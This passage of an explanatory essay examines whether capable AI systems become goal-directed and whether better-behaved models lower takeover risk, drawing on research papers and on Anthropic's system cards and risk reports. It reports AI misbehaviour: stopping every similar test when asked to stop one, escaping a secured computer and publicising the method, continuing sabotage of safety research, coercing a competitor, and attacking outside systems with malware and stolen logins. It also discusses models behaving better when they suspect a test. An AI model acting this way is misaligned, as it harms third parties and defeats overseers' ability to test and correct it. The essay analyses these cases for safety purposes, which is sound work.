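But 1,000 copies of one trained model aren't 1,000 independent systems, because they have largely the same goals. If the 1,000 are copies of ten separately trained models, the chance that at least one of the ten is extreme is only about 1%. An extreme model would, however, have about 100 copies that might cooperate.

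The reply also relies on both many systems and near-absolute power, which are hard to combine. Building many independent systems makes it more likely that one will have extreme goals, but if the systems are about equally capable, that one has many rivals and a poor chance of controlling everything. If a single system is far ahead of the rest, it has a better chance of near-absolute power, but the risk depends on whether that system has extreme goals.

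The reply succeeds only if training produces severe defects often enough to matter, in systems capable enough to act on them. We can't show this by counting possible goals. If the chance per system were one in a billion rather than one in a thousand, the chance of at least one extreme system among 1,000 would be about one in a million.

The chance may not be so tiny. Developers can't give a system a real opportunity to take over the world and then correct it if it tries, so they have to rely on what it learned from smaller temptations. Goals that produce the same behaviour in training could lead to very different behaviour when such an opportunity arises. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project also shows that a capable model can give far too little weight to the harm it does to people when trying to finish a task.

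Attacking one software project is far less extreme than accepting the disempowerment of humanity. The incident shows that training can leave a capable model with the relevant kind of defect, but gives little indication of how often the defect would be severe enough for a model to accept that outcome. That frequency depends on how developers train models and how well they test them, so it could rise or fall as systems become more capable.

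## Do AI systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable?

Even a severe defect in an AI system's goals would lead to a takeover only if the system worked steadily towards some outcome. An AI that answers questions and then stops wouldn't do that, and neither would one whose goal changed every day. The fourth linking assumption, that capable systems are goal-directed, therefore combines two claims: that capable systems will be agents, which plan and act to bring about outcomes, and that capable agents will pursue the same goal consistently.

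Either claim could be false while the other is true. A weather model can forecast accurately without acting to change the weather, and a brilliant person can stay busy without sticking to one aim for more than a week.

### Understanding without acting

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers could get many of the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. Their proposed Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts express uncertainty as probabilities. A researcher could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, and the system would give an estimate and explain it, but wouldn't try to get the drug approved.

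Such a system could help scientists with research, including research on how to build superintelligence more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if those estimates were below limits that people had set.

A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. An election forecast can change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that cause themselves to come true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world, and having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist.

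"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a Scientist AI, a proposed system built to explain and predict rather than pursue goals, should become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. If this is right, a system could become far more capable without becoming more goal-directed.

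But this would show only that capable systems don't have to be agents. People may build agents anyway, because an agent saves its owner the work of deciding what to ask and acting on the answers. Bengio and colleagues themselves report that the leading companies are focusing on agents that can do almost any human task.

A Scientist AI might also be easy to turn into an agent, because it could serve as the oracle in Armstrong's port-builder unless its developers prevented this.

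Bengio and colleagues accept that society may choose to build agents, which is one reason they propose the guardrail. They also suggest limiting what agents know, what they are allowed to do or how far ahead they can plan. Each limit would make an agent less useful, so a company that adopted them could lose customers to one that didn't.

### Planning within guardrails

In slides from a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that plan actions to fulfil an objective, and that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". His term for this approach is objective-driven AI.

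A cost module gives the predicted result of each possible sequence of actions a number, with higher numbers for worse results. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the system finds the sequence with the lowest expected cost and takes the first action in it. Guardrails are extra costs for dangerous results:

Cost of a plan = cost for the task + cost from the guardrails

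Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the counter. The short route takes two minutes and passes close to a child, while the long route takes three minutes and avoids her. If the robot gets 1 penalty point for each minute and 100 for carrying a blade near a person, the short route totals 102 points and the long route totals 3, so the robot takes the long route.

LeCun contrasts this with the way companies train language models. In the interview with Manyika, he says experts can train a model to answer common questions well, but there will always be many rarer questions they haven't covered. A guardrail that applied to every plan could cover rare situations too, as long as it detected the danger in them.

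LeCun's 2022 paper describing the design proposes a fixed cost module that the system can't change by learning. The module could include costs for pain and "hunger", such as a low battery, and rewards for curiosity, human company and praise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines the paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He thinks nobody knows how to write suitable costs for the module.

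Byrnes argues that some of these drives would give a robot reasons to escape human control. A robot that wanted to avoid a low battery might secure its own electricity supply in case people refused to recharge it. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but a robot may need curiosity to learn. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give a system reasons to seek power as a means of achieving them.

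The paper relies on social drives to make the system kind, but it describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how engineers would build them. He imagines people watching video from the robot's camera and scoring each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or is praising the robot. Engineers would then train a neural network to predict these scores and freeze it inside the cost module. The network might give an almost perfect score to video of a room full of people strapped to beds, thanking the robot for their endless supply of heroin.

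Engineers could add a rule against drugging people, but Byrnes worries more generally that the system will search for low-cost plans and find some that the cost module has scored too low by mistake. The network learned its scores from ordinary scenes, and a system that can invent new technology could create scenes unlike any of them. A better planner can search more possibilities and find more of these mistakes, so a guardrail may stop working as the system becomes more capable.

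Byrnes doesn't think the problem is impossible, because most human brains contain some mechanism that makes people care about others. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to H-JEPA, LeCun's architecture, that might meet Byrnes's objections. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun leaves the guardrail costs unspecified, but expects the design to make AI easier to understand. The system would plan explicitly, using a world model that only makes predictions, so people who could interpret that model could inspect the system's plans.

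That would be an advantage over systems whose plans are hidden. But the safety of LeCun's design depends on engineers specifying the guardrails correctly. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem, because a Scientist AI that checks an agent's actions needs a reliable way to identify harm. They say it appears impossible to formally define morally wrong behaviour without listing every case.

### Kinds and degrees of goal-directedness

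Even if people want agents, they may not want strongly goal-directed ones. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. A simple thermostat pushes a room towards a set temperature, a more capable one might also control the windows, and an extreme one might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire for the same purpose.

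The extreme thermostat is close to a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever leads to the best outcome by its own fixed standard. Grace accepts that many utility maximisers would want to control everything. She calls less consistent systems "pseudo-agents" and thinks some very useful ones could be much less like utility maximisers than people are.

Her example is a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could do the job reliably, but it wouldn't look for new ways to keep the house tidy, such as locking the children out. It would also have no reflex to make itself more consistent.

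Some writers argue that agents will become more consistent because inconsistency leaves them worse off. Grace replies that an agent's attempts to fix itself might fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges as both better and worse than pears, so it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to oranges and pears to apples, so its preferences are as inconsistent as before.

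Grace also thinks market forces both encourage and discourage goal-directedness. Goal-directed systems save people from planning every step. But if utility maximisers could cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they would also cause smaller problems that customers would dislike. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who help the company in unexpected ways. Grace therefore expects buyers to choose a moderate degree of goal-directedness, though probably more than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

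When Grace wrote in 2022, the best-known AI systems turned a prompt into text or a picture. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks on their own, so demand has already shifted somewhat towards goal-directed systems. Her argument still gives a reason to doubt that it will shift all the way to utility maximisers. We don't know how goal-directed systems would have to be before a takeover became a serious possibility.

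### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. A person's aims, for example, are harder to summarise than a snail's. If he is right, a superintelligence might be too inconsistent to pursue a bad goal all the way to a takeover.

He tested the idea with a small survey of people who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

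Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Some intelligent behaviour may also look incoherent only because observers don't understand the plan behind it.

He also pointed out that a less coherent agent can still be more effective, because an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. In an invented example, an agent with an ability of 100 that uses only 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for an agent with an ability of 10 that uses 80% coherently.

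### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper co-written by Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory on AI models. They asked whether a model that fails does so by consistently producing the same wrong result or by producing different results each time. To find out, they divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Suppose one kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, and another reads 50 grams too high half the time and 50 grams too low the other half. Both have an average squared error of 2,500. The first scale's error is all bias because it is the same every time, while the second scale's error is all variance because its readings vary but are correct on average.

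Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

It is 0% for the scale that always reads high and 100% for the other. The researchers calculated it for a whole test by adding up the variance across all the questions and dividing by the total error.

In multiple-choice tests, a model gives a probability for each answer, so the researchers used a version of the formula for probabilities:

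Error = D(y, f̄) + average of D(f̄, f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of its answers over many attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. D(y, f̄) replaces bias², and the average of D(f̄, f) replaces variance. Two other standard formulas gave similar results.

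The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model. They used five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer difficult multiple-choice science questions |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge |
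| SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in software, with automatic tests to check the code |
| Model-Written Evals | Answer questions about AI safety, such as how it views being disconnected |
| Synthetic task | Imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function |

The researchers trained their own small models for the synthetic task.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

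On every task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers first compared questions grouped by average reasoning length. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with longer than usual reasoning and the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

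The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

On the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. That would be good news, because in the classic takeover scenario a system reliably pursues the wrong objective. But these models were imitating a simple program with one clearly defined objective, so they had little opportunity to learn a different one.

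In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues say future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry that developers could reward the wrong goal by mistake and produce systems that consistently pursue it.

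The main models tested were among the best available when the team did the research in summer 2025, but much more capable ones have since come out. Among the models tested, the relationship between size and error-incoherence was mixed, so we can't use it to predict how consistent the newest models are.

### What the ratio leaves out

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more consistent. The next table compares two invented models.

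| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The ratio correctly shows that most of Model B's remaining error is inconsistent, which is useful to know because averaging several attempts reduces inconsistent error. In an experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If averaging four attempts cuts variance to a quarter, Model B's total error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, while Model A's falls only from 0.40 to 0.325.

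But Model B has only a quarter of Model A's error, and its answers also vary less. Someone who saw only the ratios of 25% and 80% might think Model B was the more erratic of the two.

A system's ability to take over depends on whether it can carry out a long plan, and that depends on its total error. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and every failure is random. A system that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the plan about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). At 99.9% per step, it completes the plan about 90% of the time. Error-incoherence is 100% in both cases because every failure is random.

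Real plans can tolerate more mistakes because an agent can notice one and try again. Hägele and colleagues point out that many actions are irreversible, so averaging several attempts is impractical. But an agent could still compare several plans before acting on one.

### Critics and Sohl-Dickstein's reply

Critics of the paper argued that error-incoherence is weak evidence about goals. A small model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer in a science test has high bias, but probably because it is unable to answer correctly, not because it is pursuing something else. A broken model that always gives the same answer would have an error-incoherence of zero. Conversely, an expert at rock-paper-scissors varies her moves on purpose, so they would show high variance even though she is always trying to win.

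Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the broken model would count as perfectly coherent, but replied that the paper is about how the errors of very capable models divide between bias and variance. He said AI companies are working to reduce total error without paying attention to this division. He would find it reassuring if most of a powerful model's remaining error were variance, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies and change over time. That would make it harder for the copies to work together on a takeover.

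The finding about longer reasoning also drew criticism. Models make more mistakes on harder questions, and there is no obvious reason for hidden bad goals to become more common at the same rate, so error-incoherence would rise with difficulty almost automatically. Comparing attempts at the same question reduces this problem, but one critic suggested that a long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the result of that comparison partly reflects the questions rather than the models.

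Another criticism was that the paper assumes away deceptive systems. Such a system might behave well in every test, apart from occasional random errors, and pursue its real goal when it had a chance to succeed. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this fits the paper's definition of bias, because the system consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That answers the objection to the definition, but the researchers can measure this bias only if the system acts on its real goal during a test, which a careful deceiver would try to avoid.

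The answer also depends on where the measurement starts. Suppose a system should never attack an outsider but does so in a share p of its runs. If an attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), which add up to a total error of p. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore 1 − p. For Claude Mythos 5, it is 79% when calculated from the nine unsanctioned runs out of 43, but 0% in the replay, where the system continued the attack in all 25 trials. Rare sabotage would therefore score as almost entirely incoherent, even if the system carried it out carefully.

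Hägele and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't expect AI to pursue a goal coherently unless developers put in considerable effort, because very few possible AI systems would do so. Critics pointed out that very few would write grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces systems that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, saying that developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. The argument therefore doesn't show whether developers will get AI to pursue goals coherently before they get it to pursue the right ones.

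After this criticism, the researchers revised their blog post to clarify that they measured only the share of error due to variance. Sohl-Dickstein still thinks that trends measured in real models will predict superintelligent behaviour better than thought experiments will. That is reasonable, but measurements are most useful when they cover the behaviour people are worried about. Most of the paper's tasks have known correct answers and give a model no opportunity to gain power.

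### Do preferences become more consistent?

Research on what models say they prefer suggests the opposite. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models have more coherent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They varied the order of the options to account for any tendency to choose the first one.

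The researchers tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model likes it. Because a model's answers can vary, they treated each utility as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. If the formula predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit a single ranking.

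The fit improved as models became larger. Circular preferences, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in less than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers checked. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results.

Two of the experiments are closer to testing goal-directedness. In one, larger models were more likely to value a situation by its likely outcomes, as an agent that plans ahead would. In the other, models gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

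Larger models were more averse to having their preferences reversed in the future, which fits the idea that agents protect their goals. But they also tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. More coherent preferences could therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on what it prefers.

These results are compatible with the Hot Mess findings. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's short answers fit a single preference ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model's mistakes repeat. A model could have stable preferences and still make random mistakes during a long task, as people often do.

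The rankings may not fully apply outside the original test. According to a later paper, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's preferences change with the context in which it is used. The paper notes that Mazeika and colleagues treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. If some of them depend on the model's role or instructions, a single ranking is a misleading guide to what the model will do in different jobs.

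*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in models' estimates of a person's preferences in money. If a model estimates that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, it should also estimate that she would need $4 to accept the pen in place of the mug. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and the paper concludes that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. This is only indirect evidence about goals, because the models were judging what someone else wanted.

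*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirmed that seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, have consistent rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies. Rankings learned from some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94%. But the paper reports that these preferences did not work as incentives for the models' behaviour.

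That gap matters because being goal-directed means acting on preferences. A man who always says he would rather visit Rome than Paris has a consistent preference, but he may never save for the trip or book a flight. The fourth assumption holds only if capable systems put sustained effort into getting what they prefer.

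## If newer models behave better, does the risk fall?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities, behaviour and risks, for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model was the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on almost every dimension it could measure. That seems hard to reconcile with its other claim, that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

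The company explained this with a comparison to mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain, so they may face more danger than the novice's clients do.

Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability increases the risk:

- When a more capable model does act badly, it can cause more harm.
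- It often completes tasks in ways that an ordinary user wouldn't think of, which makes its work harder to check at a glance.
- People can rely on it for longer stretches, so they give it more access and watch it less closely.

For the third reason, good behaviour can itself add to the danger. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview unusually reliable, so they used it more widely than earlier models, often with more access and less supervision.

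They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test that was no longer producing useful results. It stopped every similar test anyone in the company was running, despite warnings to be careful. In another, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

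Anthropic believes the model was recklessly trying to finish its tasks in these cases, not pursuing a hidden goal. Anthropic then changed the training and saw no misbehaviour that severe in the final version.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* criticises the comparison because a guide's clients choose to climb. It suggests that people are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. The criticism is fair about who bears the risk, since an AI agent can harm people who never chose to use it, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's explanation of why a more careful model can be more dangerous.

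### How harm can double while behaviour improves

A simple formula shows how this can happen:

Expected harm = consequential actions × rate of bad actions × average severity

A consequential action is one that could do real damage if it went wrong, such as changing a company's payment system. The rate is the share of those actions that are bad, and it depends mostly on the model's propensities. Severity depends more on the model's capability and access.

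The figures in this table are invented. The newer model's rate of bad actions is a tenth of the older model's, but people use it for five times as many consequential actions, and each bad action does four times as much harm.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Rate of bad actions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Number of bad actions | 100 | 50 |
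| Average harm from each | 1 unit | 4 units |
| Expected harm | 100 units | 200 units |

Expected harm doubles even though the newer model behaves ten times better and causes half as many incidents, so someone who counted only incidents would wrongly think the world had become safer.

Suppose more generally that actions rise by a factor of *a*, severity rises by a factor of *b* and the rate falls by a factor of *k*. Then:

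New harm ÷ old harm = (a × b) ÷ k

Harm falls only if k is greater than a × b. In the example, a × b is 20, so the rate would have to fall more than twentyfold.

The formula suits ordinary accidents better than takeover, because it uses an average. The newer model's 200 units of harm could come from 50 moderate accidents, or from 49 trivial ones and a single disaster. We can't infer how likely the disaster is from a lower rate of moderate accidents, especially if the disaster would have a different cause. For instance, a model that deletes the wrong files out of carelessness is behaving very differently from one that plans to escape human control.

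But the same reasoning applies to the product that gives the risk of takeover, where better behaviour also has to outweigh greater ability.

### Where behaviour improved and where it didn't

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview showed less than half as much behaviour related to deception as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Testers who tried to get the model to help with misuse also succeeded less than half as often.

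Two other results were worse. In one test, researchers gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. A late version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In the other, Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated business. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies unless the competitor let it dictate prices. Neither of the older models in the comparison did anything like this.

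The next major model, Claude Mythos 5, showed no further improvement in overall behaviour. Anthropic rated it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. However, it achieved the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads. Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low when announcing the model.

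That description now looks too reassuring. Mythos 5 later attacked a stranger's software project in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, and it caused the worst of several incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic has since admitted that it saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its checks before release.

Anthropic then built a simulation based on one of those incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

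A drop from 80% to 30% reduces the rate by a factor of about 2.7. According to the formula, expected harm in such situations would fall only if the number of consequential actions multiplied by their severity grew by a smaller factor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the model is at least as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, but no published figure measures how much more harm a typical attack would do. We therefore can't say whether the improvement was large enough to reduce expected harm.

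Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, also had mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The same model never attacked in the UK institute's replays, so a model can be cautious about harming strangers on its own initiative and still be too willing to help a malicious user.

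The latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two new models cost less than their predecessors and produce text up to 30% faster. Customers usually use a product more when it improves and gets cheaper, so the models will probably take a greater number of consequential actions.

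The record doesn't show behaviour steadily improving or worsening as models become more capable. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6 and mostly behaved better. Mythos 5 behaved much worse in the simulated attack than its successors, which were about as capable or more so. This fits the view that a model's behaviour depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

### From "very low" to "low"

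Anthropic also publishes an overall rating of the risk from misaligned models, though this isn't an estimate of the chance of takeover. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, considers models used heavily inside powerful organisations, such as AI companies. Such a model could abuse its access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's control. Several of these actions would be plausible early steps towards a takeover.

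The update divides the question much as the takeover argument does. A model causes harm in one of these ways only if it attempts the action and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses alignment to estimate the chance of an attempt, and monitoring and security to estimate the chance that it succeeds.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
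| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The change in August came with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents at length, the company separates misalignment that it knows about from misalignment that it might have missed. It divides the latter into "pervasive" misalignment, which would show itself in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each of these it considers three things:

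Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The simpler formula for expected harm omits the last factor. In the invented example, safeguards that prevented 60% of the newer model's harm would cut that harm from 200 units to 80. If the older model had no such safeguards, the newer one would then be safer.

Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its individual claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. The system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes this uncertainty to the recent disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

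The new rating therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic measured an increase in bad behaviour. But greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of risk, as another invented example shows. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the true rate is one in a thousand. The expected rate is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011, or about 1 in 91,000

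If the company's confidence drops to 90%, the expected rate rises roughly ninefold, to about 1 in 9,900, even though the model hasn't changed. Most of the expected danger comes from the possibility that the company has badly misjudged its model.

Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is the better rating but finds some of the supporting claims weak. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because a model might be misaligned specifically when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has the leverage to gain a great deal. A good record in ordinary use would give little reassurance about such a model.

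He also criticises Anthropic's list of eight specific dangers, because ruling those out doesn't rule out others, particularly if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment written for METR. The review is based only on the report itself, so it isn't an independent check of the report's underlying data.

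Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best public models. Keeping the model internal reduces the number of people who could misuse it or suffer from its mistakes. But it doesn't remove the danger from use inside the company, where models help to build their successors, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from that use than from customers' use.

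### What tests miss

All these judgements depend on measuring how often models misbehave, which is hard when misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic's researchers generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts for Mythos Preview. If they found no case of some behaviour in 300,000 relevant tests, they could be 95% confident that its rate in such tests was below about 1 in 100,000. A popular model may perform millions of tasks a day, so even a lower rate could produce many cases.

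Tests can also miss behaviour that appears in real use. Anthropic had specialists check Mythos Preview for serious misalignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model as an agent. They missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff gave the model real work. One reason was that automated testers struggle to imitate long working sessions on networked computers.

A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer in testing than it is in ordinary use.

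Anthropic looks for this awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in what it writes. For recent models, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

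| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026). Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and that the company's confusing wording makes it unclear even how common the awareness was.

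The complaint is justified, because the 43% figure doesn't show how awareness affected the model's behavior. The test results would still be a good guide to ordinary use if awareness only led the model to remark that a scenario looked artificial, but not if it led the model to drop a harmful plan.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts overall, and never in the 43% where awareness affects its choices. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75%. If those transcripts resemble ordinary use, the audit understates the model's rate of misbehaviour by a factor of less than two, which is much smaller than a tenfold difference in behaviour.

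But models may recognise some kinds of test more often than others. A scenario in which an AI could seize power is hard to make believable, so a model might recognise 95% of such tests even if it recognised far fewer of the others. If it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised one, its true rate of misbehaviour would be 20 times the measured rate (1 ÷ 0.05). A model determined to hide its goals could lower the measured rate further by also behaving well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested. As Mowshowitz points out, evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

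Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation of a real attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Someone who shoots a character in a video game isn't necessarily willing to shoot a person, so these results may overstate the danger.

One way to find out is to suppress the internal activity that seems to represent being in a test, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic ran an audit of this kind on an early version of Mythos Preview. Publishing the difference in behaviour with and without suppression for each new model would answer much of cheema's complaint.

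An earlier figure for Mythos Preview isn't comparable with those in the table. In about 29% of transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which is a weaker criterion than acting on that possibility. The rise from 29% to 43% therefore partly reflects a change in what Anthropic measured, and the true increase could be larger or smaller.

### The incidents of 2026

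The disclosures that made Anthropic less certain concerned AI agents that had attacked real computer systems during tests. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have been able to reach the internet, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

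All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, like the UK institute's test. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the other incidents, models broke into systems belonging to real companies or other third parties.

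The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the original search. In the UK institute's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five. The models and exercises differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how often a model behaves badly depends on the situation. An average over many easy tasks can hide a high rate in the few where a model is stuck and a harmful shortcut is available.

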